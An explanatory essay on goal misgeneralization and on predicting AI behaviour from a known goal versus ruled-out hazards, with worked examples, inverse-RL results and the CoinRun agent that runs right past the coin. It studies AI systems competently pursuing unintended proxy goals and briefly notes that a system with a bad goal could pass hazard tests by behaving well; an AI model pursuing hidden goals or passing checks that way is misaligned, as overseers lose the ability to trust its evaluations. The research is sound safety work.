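# Predicting AI Behavior in New Situations from a Known Goal or from Ruled-Out Hazards

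## Learned goals and unfamiliar situations

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system, in a situation unlike those in its training, keeps its skill but uses it to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Two 2022 papers put the idea into its present form. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including a video-game agent that ran to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) supplied the name and a second definition. In 2018, Paul Christiano had already separated "benign" failures, where a system loses its competence, from "malign" ones, where it competently pursues the wrong goal.

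Here, a system's goal means whatever its behavior consistently brings about across situations, whether or not the system desires that outcome or stores it as an explicit target. Researchers call a situation "out of distribution" when it differs from the training situations in a way that may matter to behavior. Deployed systems meet such situations all the time, and the question is whether an observer can predict what they will do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers now train their most advanced models in several stages, some of them meant to shape the model's values, and that the field still lacks a predictive understanding of the resulting behavior.

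### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, and a reward function written by the designers gives the results a numerical score. The training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. In Brown and Young's mazes, for instance, the program earns +1 for reaching a certain colored shape and −0.1 for every other step, and the attempt ends after 200 steps. A short path to the shape therefore scores best.

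Training of this kind produces a policy, a rule that takes what the system observes and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. After training, the policy runs without the reward function. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) warns that a policy trained on a reward often does not keep seeking that reward, especially where deployment differs from training. The survey lists a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training among the advances the field still needs.

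### Why many goals fit one record

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse searching mazes for cheese to show how training can leave open which goal a system learns. In nearly every maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner. The intended goal is "go to the cheese", but the mouse could instead learn the proxy goal "go to the corner". A proxy goal earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere.

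Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in maze $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}$ for the same quantity under the proxy. A maze fails to distinguish the two goals when

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, when every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Training in such a maze exerts no pressure against perfect corner-seeking, because the corner-seeker collects everything a cheese-seeker would.

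Training mazes with the cheese away from the corner discourage corner-seeking only if there are enough of them. Suppose total reward always lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes distinguish the two goals. A perfect corner-seeker loses nothing on the other mazes and at most 1 on each of these, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, a corner-seeker is an acceptable result whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. For example, one distinguishing maze in a thousand is not enough to rule out a corner-seeker if training stops 0.001 short of the best average.

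Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider training that contains no situation revealing which of two goals an agent has learned. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals make exactly the same policies optimal in every training distribution. If the second goal leads to very poor results by the designers' measure somewhere outside such an environment, and the training method does not favor some agents over others when all are fully capable in training, the method may return an agent that pursues the second goal. The result does not show how likely this is.

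One example is an AI trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the goals "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would say" score identically in training. They lead to different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to catch. Labeling the same snippets more carefully wouldn't help, since the labels contain no errors to fix.

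Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for a system to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but the system may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended goal or produce reward more often. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but it isn't enough to reliably predict what a particular system will learn.

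### Competent at the wrong thing, or not competent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers or users give the system does not accurately reflect what they want. The system's score distinguishes the two, because a system that exploits a badly written reward function scores high on it, while a system that misgeneralizes pursues a different goal and scores low, even if the function is correct.

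A capability failure, in which the system stops acting competently, also produces a low score. In the slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this by changing the contrast of the images that a game-playing agent sees. Nobody could distinguish this failure from competent pursuit of the wrong goal by the score alone, so a definition has to take the behavior into account.

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. To measure whether a system appears to optimize something, they borrow a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) that compares two ways of describing the system. A device description lists the output for each input. An agent description names something the system optimizes and derives its actions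 from that. The device description is clearly better for a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of the fall. A thermostat is a borderline case. For a Go-playing neural network, "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the mechanical description, which is an enormous list of arbitrary-looking numbers.

The calculation starts from a trajectory $\tau$, the recorded sequence of observations and moves. The observer draws up a set of possible goals, works out how probable $\tau$ would be if an agent pursued each of them with occasional slips, and averages the results into $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. The same procedure over a set of possible reaction tables gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. With even odds at the outset, Bayes' rule yields

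$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they steered around a small grid containing four balloons. The method classified the triangle as an agent when it went straight to one balloon, and also when it took 66 steps to reach another where 36 would have been enough. It classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles or turned at every wall, although a human watching it turn at the walls might well say that it "wants to avoid walls".

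Langosco and colleagues therefore say that a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, counting every accessible square as a possible goal. The middle columns below give negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

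| Behavior | As agent | As device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place; shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; shortest path to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Unfamiliar start; random wandering | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved; shortest path to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralizing behavior in the second row counts as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, compared with 0.0674 for the capability failure in the third row. This is only a sanity check on the definition, because the researchers constructed all four kinds of trajectory by rule, without a neural network, to imitate what trained agents might do.

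In the third row, the device description won only narrowly and explained almost nothing, since fifty moves picked at random from four directions would score about 50 × ln 4, or 69, on the same scale. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for a random walk. They found a 0.92 probability that it was a device, although both descriptions fitted it badly. A low probability of agency can therefore mean that neither a goal nor a simple reaction rule fits the behavior well.

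The measure is hard to use outside toy grid environments. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to write a sensible starting list of goals and that the computation soon becomes intractable. For each of their video-game agents, they proposed a plausible goal but acknowledged that other goals might explain the same behavior.

Shah and colleagues instead define goal misgeneralization without using probabilities. They call behavior consistent with a goal if the system performs that task well in the setting at hand, so the same behavior can be consistent with several goals. For goal misgeneralization to occur, the system's behavior in the new setting must be consistent with some unintended goal and inconsistent with the intended one, and the system must still have the capabilities the intended goal requires. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if a little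 extra training or a better prompt would quickly get it to do the task well.

The last requirement can change whether a case counts as goal misgeneralization. Suppose the code checker repeats the engineer's mistakes on subtle bugs. If it could spot those bugs after slight adjustment, both definitions can count this as goal misgeneralization. If it has no ability to spot them, Shah and colleagues' definition excludes the case, while Langosco and colleagues' definition could still include it, because the goal "agree with the engineer" explains the behavior well. The difference matters little for forecasting, since an observer who knows the goal can predict the checker's answers either way. It matters more for fixing the problem, because a checker that can't spot the bugs needs that ability as well as a better goal.

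Neither the idea of goal misgeneralization nor Shah and colleagues' definition of it depends on reward. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a companion post to their paper, points out that any learning system can fail this way. It cites the language model Gopher, which learned a task from a few examples in its prompt and then asked its user redundant questions.

### What a goal can forecast, and what an exclusion can

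People predict one another by attributing goals and beliefs, and Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, extend this to animals and machines. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and an observer who describes it that way can guess how bears will respond to a warming climate. The paper's claim about AI is that if we assume a system is competent, its past behavior partly determines its behavior in new environments.

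Knowing a system's goal helps predict its behavior only if the system pursues that goal competently. Levine describes a thermostat whose output someone has rewired from a heater to an air conditioner. Each drop in temperature now triggers more cooling, so the room gets steadily colder. "It keeps the room near the set temperature" described the thermostat well before the rewiring but no longer predicts what it will do. Similarly, if an agent starts wandering at random through a grid, its earlier goal doesn't help predict where it will go. In goal misgeneralization, the system still competently pursues a goal, so an observer who knows that goal has some chance of foreseeing the failure. Langosco and colleagues argue that this may also be the more dangerous kind of failure, because a capable system pursuing a wrong goal can do far more harm than an incompetent one can do by accident.

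A known goal here means a positive statement of what a system pursues, specific enough that someone could use it to predict what the system will do in a new situation. Shah and colleagues imagine a digital assistant that arranged its user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and learned to book restaurant tables, because the user always wanted that at the time. When the pandemic comes, the user would rather meet friends by video. Anyone who knew that the assistant's goal was to book restaurants, not to arrange what the user wants, could have predicted that it would propose a restaurant.

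Safety testing often yields a different kind of knowledge, about which hazards can be ruled out. Developers draw up a hazard list of dangerous goals or behaviors, such as sabotage or deception, and test a system for each. An excluded hazard is an item on the list that tests or other evidence have ruled out for that system. Similarly, parents who run a criminal-record check on a babysitter learn something useful from a clean result, but they can't predict from it whether the babysitter will get the children to bed by eight.

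How much either kind of knowledge is worth in practice depends on the particular case, and four questions bring that out.

1. How did anyone come to know the goal, and when? An advance forecast is a prediction fixed before anyone saw the new behavior. A goal that researchers read off the behavior afterwards will always fit it, and it earns credit only if it goes on to predict something else.
2. What did the goal forecast? "Go to the top-left corner" names a place and can turn out wrong. "Do well in mazes" is compatible with nearly any path.
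3. How often was the forecast right? The answer needs a count and something to compare it with, since a coin toss between two objects is right half the time.
4. What would a hazard list have said about the same behavior? A mouse that walks to an empty corner is not sabotaging or deceiving anyone, so a list made up of those two items would pass it and give no hint of where it was going.

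## What a known goal implies and what a list of ruled-out goals implies

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent should want and believe, given its purpose and position, and expects it to act accordingly. One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. An opponent can work out the best move and expect the computer to play it, whereas nobody could predict the move from the currents in its circuits, and working through its program would take far too long. Levine considers the stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

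### Predicting the result without the steps

Asking which move is best helps predict a player's move only if the predictor can find the best move. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, considers a weak player watching the former world champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player would guess the same moves for both grandmasters. Believing that Kasparov is stronger still lets the weak player predict something, which is that the game will end in a position where Kasparov has won. That forecast allows an enormous number of final positions but also rules out an enormous number. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can predict that they will arrive there.

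If an agent moves one square at a time on a grid and its goal lies five squares east and five squares north, 252 routes are equally short. Knowing the goal lets us predict where the agent will end up, but gives us no reason to expect one of these routes over another. The agent's other tendencies may then determine its route. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a marked square in a grid with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, a preference that nobody could have derived from the instruction.

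In comments on *Belief in Intelligence*, readers questioned how remarkable such forecasts are. One observed that a thermostat set to 20°C allows the same kind of forecast, since you can predict the temperature but not when the heating will come on. Another pointed out that a pinball always ends up in the hole, although gravity has no plan. One reply was that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will go, but a spectator given the odds of each of Kasparov's moves couldn't predict the winner without also knowing that he was trying to win. The difference is easiest to see when something blocks the way, because a pinball stops at a barrier while a driver who finds a road closed takes another one.

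All of these forecasts assume something about beliefs and skill as well as goals. Yudkowsky's passenger has to trust that the friend plans well enough and knows the city. Levine describes a pizza-delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. An observer who knew only the drone's goal would not foresee that it will set the pizza down in traffic. Skill matters too, since in Arghal and colleagues' grids the model chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser, although its assigned goal stayed the same. Arghal and colleagues warn that such consistent failure can look like the absence of a goal.

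### Rewards that carry over to a changed environment

In reinforcement learning, a goal is naturally written as a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer a reward that would explain an agent's behavior. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. In a maze, for example, a policy amounts to a list of turns, and moving one wall can make many of them wrong, but "reach the exit" still describes the task. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), however, the claim about reward functions is a presupposition of the field that no one had shown to be true.

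Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine (2017) tested this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an expert on a true reward, then hid that reward and gave a learning program only recordings of the expert. They trained a classifier inside the program to distinguish the expert's moves from the program's own, while training the program's policy to produce moves that the classifier would label as the expert's. Once the two sets of moves looked alike, the researchers could extract a reward from the classifier.

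The trouble is that such a reward can absorb facts about the training environment. Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, let $\gamma$ be a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and let $\Phi$ assign any number at all to each state. Then the reward

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

has the same best policy as $r$, because the bonuses cancel out along any route. But each bonus depends on where an action led in the old environment. After a wall moves, $\hat r$ still pays for the old turn.

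Fu and colleagues therefore forced the program to separate a reward that depends only on the current state from a correction that absorbs the bonuses. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are connected in a suitable way, then a state-only reward that accounts for the expert's behavior in one environment equals the true reward plus a constant. The two rewards then have the same best policy under any dynamics, the rules for what each action leads to.

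Two experiments changed the dynamics after the program had recovered a reward. In one, set in a small maze, the agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In each altered environment, they trained a new policy on the recovered reward and scored it by the true reward. The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

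| What the researchers carried over | Altered maze | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Recovered reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Recovered reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the recovered state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. With the ant, it led to only about two-fifths of the true reward's score, but the ant still learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, a gait absent from the recordings. The copied policy failed in both environments, although it had done almost as well as the expert on the undamaged ant.

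This is good evidence that a description of a goal can hold information that a copy of the behavior lacks. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because Fu and colleagues trained a new policy after each change. Predicting an already trained system is more like predicting the copied policy, which kept to the old path and got stuck at the wall. A forecast that this policy would reach the target would have been wrong, even though the expert it copied was aiming for the target.

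Later attempts to reproduce the transfer had mixed results. *f-IRL* (2020) reports that Fu and colleagues' method did not match its published performance on the ant, although a different method for recovering rewards also got the disabled ant to crawl forward. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares two standard training algorithms, PPO and SAC, for recovering rewards. In one group of tests, rewards recovered with PPO transferred well and those recovered with SAC transferred poorly.

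### Five goals that fit the same record

Suppose an observer has watched an agent play many levels of a game, and five possible goals fit everything it did. Three are harmless, and the observer gives each a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.30. The other two are hazardous and have a credence of 0.05 each. In a new level, each harmless goal would lead to a different outcome, while both hazardous goals would lead to the same harm. Assume for now that the agent always achieves its goal.

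We can measure the observer's uncertainty about the outcome in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_i$, the uncertainty is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

The harm counts as one outcome with probability 0.10, whichever hazardous goal causes it. The three harmless outcomes together contribute 1.563 bits of uncertainty and the harm contributes 0.332, for a total of 1.90 bits. If the observer rules out both hazardous goals, the credence in each harmless goal rises to one third, and the uncertainty falls to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If the observer learns which goal the agent has, no uncertainty remains.

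| What the observer knows | Uncertainty about the outcome | Chance that the best guess is right | Chance of the listed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five goals fit the record | 1.90 bits | 30% | 10% |
| Neither hazardous goal is the agent's | 1.58 bits | 33% | 0 |
| The agent has one particular harmless goal | 0 bits | 100% | 0 |

Ruling out the hazards therefore barely helps to predict what the agent will do. It removes about a sixth of the uncertainty and raises the chance that the best guess is right by three percentage points.

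The last row holds only if the agent is perfectly competent. If the agent reached its goal only 80% of the time and otherwise ended up in one particular dead end, an observer who knew the goal would still have 0.72 bits of uncertainty.

### What an exclusion predicts

Ruling out a hazard still predicts that the agent will not cause that harm, and the agent's behavior could prove this prediction wrong. In the example, ruling out the hazard lowers the probability of the harm from 10% to zero.

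If a hazard test instead shows that the agent has one of the two hazardous goals, the observer knows exactly what will happen in the new level, even without knowing which one it has. Averaged over both results, a perfect test would remove 0.47 bits of uncertainty, somewhat more than the 0.31 bits that a clean result removes.

How much an observer learns from a clean result depends on how many harmless candidates remain. If the observer had started with only one harmless goal, at a credence of 0.90, and the same two hazardous ones, ruling out the hazardous goals would identify the goal and make the outcome certain. Elimination works this way whenever the original list of candidates is complete and short, but for a trained network, the list of harmless goals that fit its record is usually long and incomplete.

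More importantly, the observer may not need to know the outcome. Suppose deploying the agent is worth 1 if it does anything harmless and −20 if it causes the harm. With all five goals still possible, deployment has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20, or −1.1, so the observer should not deploy the agent. Once the hazardous goals are ruled out, the expected value is 1. Ruling them out provides little information measured in bits, but it reverses the decision, and learning which harmless goal the agent has would not change it again.

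Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this point in general form. They write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ for whatever someone wants to work out from it. The data are sufficient if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards, so that any two rewards the data can't tell apart give the same answer. Identifying the reward uniquely is often unnecessary for this reason. If $g$ is "does the agent cause the listed harm?", the three surviving goals in the example all give the answer no, and the observer can stop there. If $g$ is "which outcome will follow?", they give three different answers. A warehouse manager who has to keep a robot from running people over can make do with the first kind of answer, but one who has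 to plan around the robot's route can't.

The case for exclusion is weaker when the test is imperfect. If a test misses hazardous goals half the time, a clean result lowers the chance of harm only to 5.3%, and deployment in the example still has a slightly negative expected value. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with a bad goal could also pass because behaving well serves that goal. This matters for language models that developers check against lists of misbehavior before release.

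Even a perfect test gives no information about harm from goals that aren't on the list. Suppose the observer has misjudged one of the three "harmless" goals, and it would in fact do damage in the new level. A clean result raises the credence in that goal from 0.30 to 0.33, because the credence removed from the excluded hazards is spread over the remaining goals. The chance of damage from the misjudged goal is then one in three, even though the table gives zero for the listed harm. Such misjudgments are easy to make. One of Shah and colleagues' agents, for example, did badly by following a partner that misled it, though following a more experienced partner sounds like a safe goal.

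An observer who knew that the agent's goal was to follow its partner could have predicted what would happen with a bad partner, whether or not anyone had listed bad partners as a hazard. The main advantage of a known goal is that an observer can use it to predict harms that nobody anticipated when drawing up the tests.

### What behavior can reveal about a goal

In the worked example, the observer learns the goal directly. Inferring it from behavior is much harder. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the difficulty into two kinds, one of which is harmless.

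Representational unidentifiability comes mostly from the choice of units for reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the agent's best behavior unchanged everywhere. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can distinguish the two sets, but forecasts don't depend on the difference. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) therefore argue in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that finding the right family of equivalent rewards is enough for perfect generalization to new tasks.

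Experimental unidentifiability is the kind that makes forecasts unreliable, as with the mouse whose past behavior fits both seeking the cheese and seeking the corner. In one of Amin and Singh's grids, an agent takes the shortest path to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. It may value only $x$, or it may also value another square, $y$, a little less and pass through $y$ whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Watching it longer in the same grid won't show which is true, but moving the walls can. If the agent heads for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, the observer learns that it values $y$ and something about how much.

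Amin and Singh show that an observer who can build any environment out of the same states needs few of them to learn how much an agent values each state. The observer first has the agent choose between pairs of states. Each round of choices halves the number of candidates for the agent's favorite, and the observer finds its least favorite in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between its favorite and least favorite states. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows how much the agent values that state. With $d$ states and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, the number of environments grows only in proportion to $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that when an agent acts partly at random, observing it under the same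 reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discounts on future reward, can determine that reward up to a constant.

These results are encouraging for anyone who can experiment freely on an agent that always acts optimally, sees everything relevant, and keeps the same reward in every environment. Arghal and colleagues think agents built on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. The last condition is a particular problem here because the observer is trying to find out whether a system keeps pursuing the same goal in a new environment.

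Observing an agent only in familiar environments can leave its goal largely undetermined. For example, an agent might be in a room with a lever that opens the door and a button that does nothing. If one possible reward is for opening the door and another is for pulling the lever, both favor pulling the lever. They favor different actions only after someone swaps the wires, so that the button opens the door.

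| Action and result | Wiring under which it happens | Reward for opening the door | Reward for pulling the lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull lever, door opens | Old | 1 | 1 |
| Press button, door stays shut | Old | 0 | 0 |
| Pull lever, door stays shut | New | 0 | 1 |
| Press button, door opens | New | 1 | 0 |

The two rewards agree on everything that can happen under the old wiring, so even an unlimited record of the agent's behavior there would fit both. They lead to opposite actions once the wiring changes.

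Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any choice of expected rewards for the actions whose results change, there is a reward that matches the true one under the old dynamics and has the chosen values under the new. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an action that is a mistake under the true reward in the new environment can therefore be the best one under a reward that was equivalent in the old environment.

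The proof relies on rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, as "pull lever, door stays shut" does. Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only rewards for being in a state, such as the door being open. Whether a recovered goal transfers therefore depends on which goals the observer considered. It is sometimes reasonable to assume that an agent cares about states and not about how it reaches them, but the observer can't confirm this from the old record. Many of the rewards in Skalse and colleagues' proof are bizarre, but the observer can't dismiss all the alternatives as contrived, because "pull the lever" is at least as simple as "get the door open".

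Ruling out goals has the same problem. If a harmful result was impossible under the old dynamics, the agent's behavior there can't rule out a reward that favors that result. A hazard test that finds nothing is weak evidence about the new situation unless it included the new dynamics or something close enough to them.

### Whether every behavior fits some goal

In 2018, Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, raised a more basic objection. Some utility function fits any behavior whatsoever, including that of a robot that does nothing but twitch. Take any policy $\pi$ and any complete history $h$ of what happened, and define

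$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is one that } \pi \text{ would take} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy $\pi$ maximizes $U$ by construction. Amin and Singh describe an even simpler way to fit any behavior perfectly. If an agent receives the same reward for everything, all behavior is optimal, and no number of experiments can rule this explanation out. If "it has a goal" means only that some function of this sort exists, then it is true of everything and doesn't help predict behavior.

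The objection is correct, so a goal that an observer constructs from an agent's behavior can't be used to predict that behavior. Writing down $U$ requires already knowing what $\pi$ would do in every situation, including the new one. A constant reward can't be used to predict behavior either, because it is compatible with whatever the agent does next.

A goal helps predict behavior if it comes from a short list of simple goals that the observer fixed in advance. Consider an agent that makes ten moves on an open grid, choosing from four directions each time. There are 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and only 4,092 of them, about 0.4%, are shortest routes to the square where they end. Knowing that the agent is taking a shortest route somewhere therefore rules out more than 99% of the sequences, and knowing that its destination is five squares east and five north rules out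 all but 252. Knowing only that it maximizes some utility function rules out none. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices also tests behavior against a set of goals chosen beforehand. Arghal and colleagues point to a 2024 measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which builds on Dennett and scores goals by how well they predict what the agent does.

A list of simple goals can omit the true one, just as a list of hazards can omit a danger, but a missing goal is easier to discover. If an observer forecasts that the agent will walk to one square and it walks to another, the observer can revise the list. An observer who has only ruled out hazards has not predicted where the agent will go, so they won't discover a missing hazard until the agent causes harm that nobody had listed.

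## The CoinRun agent that ran right instead of fetching the coin

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a single coin at the right end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2018) introduced it to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. A program builds each level from a seed number, so researchers can generate as many as they like. Touching any of the saws, lava or moving enemies along the way kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps, and only taking the coin earns a reward.

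Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for each coin. The agent chose each action from a single image of the game, with no memory of earlier ones. In all the training levels, the coin was at the far right, by the end wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

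### A goal named after the fact

The goal "move right" easily explains this behavior. In the training levels, it is a perfect proxy for fetching the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent with this goal picks it up only if the coin is on its route. The agent may jump over the coin, and it won't turn back if it misses it.

But the researchers proposed this goal after seeing the behavior, so they had not used it to predict that behavior. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) explain in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the paper, that they moved the coin to induce a failure. They evidently suspected that the agent might not follow the coin, but they inferred its goal by watching it play. They were also a little loose about that goal, describing it in one passage as reaching the far right end of the level and in another as moving as far right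 as possible. They thought the agent had learned to move right because that is such a simple rule for choosing actions.

The agent didn't always miss the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. But an agent that only moves right would hit many coins by accident. They wrote a simple script that moved right, sometimes jumping and sometimes pressing down, without looking at the screen, and it got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

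Across so many levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. But the trained agent also avoids lava and monsters, and it would collect more coins by accident if it survived longer. In one level, Armstrong and colleagues saw it jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it, as expected of an agent that moves right. The forecast "move right" was wrong in another level, where the agent got stuck on the left in front of some monsters and never reached the end.

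### Through the end wall

"Move right" and "reach the end wall" lead to the same behavior in every ordinary level, wherever the coin is, because the wall is as far right as the character can go. To tell the two goals apart, Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the character could walk through the wall. An agent trying to move right should keep going, while one trying to reach the wall should stop there. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, or attempts at a level, and went through it every time.

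| Possible goal | Coin at the right end | Coin in a random place | Wall the agent can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coin | Reaches the coin | Goes to the coin | Depends on where the coin is |
| Reach the end wall | Reaches the coin | Often misses the coin | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Reaches the coin | Often misses the coin | Keeps going |
| What the agent did | Reached the coin | Often missed the coin | Kept going, 114 times out of 114 |

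If the agent stopped at the wall even 3% of the time, it would have had only about a 3% chance of getting through 114 episodes without doing so. This result is much better evidence for "move right" than the missed coins are. The 2021 version included both descriptions before the 2022 version reported the test, and the new levels could have shown either to be wrong. But the 2021 version did not quite forecast the result, because it used the two descriptions interchangeably and a reader could have drawn either prediction from it.

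"Reach the end wall" could mean being at the wall or touching it once. Perhaps the agent was trying to touch the wall, then kept running because nothing in training had taught it what to do next. Such an agent would also go through the wall. The test is therefore strong evidence against a goal of being at the wall and weaker evidence against a goal of touching it once.

### What the critic valued

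Another part of the same agent pointed to the wall. The training algorithm, PPO, is an actor-critic method, which means that the network has two outputs. The actor is the agent's policy, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Suppose $o_t$ is the image at step $t$, $V(o_t)$ is the critic's estimate, and $G_t$ is the reward that actually follows. In simplified form, training depends on the difference

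$$A_t = G_t - V(o_t).$$

When $A_t$ is positive, the action went better than the critic predicted, and training makes the actor more likely to repeat it; a negative $A_t$ has the opposite effect. After training, the actor alone controls the character, so the actor's and critic's outputs can respond to different things without the mismatch affecting any move.

Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from the game. Its estimates were highest when the end wall was in view, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall and wrongly predicted that it would stop there.

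The split may arise because the two outputs have different tasks. Training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin $k$ steps away is worth $10 \times 0.999^k$, or 9.99 at one step and about 9.05 at a hundred. The critic therefore has to estimate how close the end of the level is, and a big wall is an excellent sign that it is near. The wall is of little use to the actor, because moving right was the correct policy whether or not a wall was on the screen.

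Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar split in Procgen, the suite of games that includes CoinRun. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the actor's network tended to keep information relevant to choosing actions, and the critic's kept information about future reward and how the game unfolds. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the actor and critic shared most of one network, so this result supports the explanation only indirectly.

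An observer who had consulted the agent's critic, which estimates its chance of success, before anyone moved the coin might have made a worse mistake. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced which objects on the screen affected a CoinRun agent's value estimate, and coins were among them. At one point the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. An observer could naturally have concluded that this agent was after coins. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) later tested the same agent on levels with displaced coins, and it ran past them, as the paper's own agent did.

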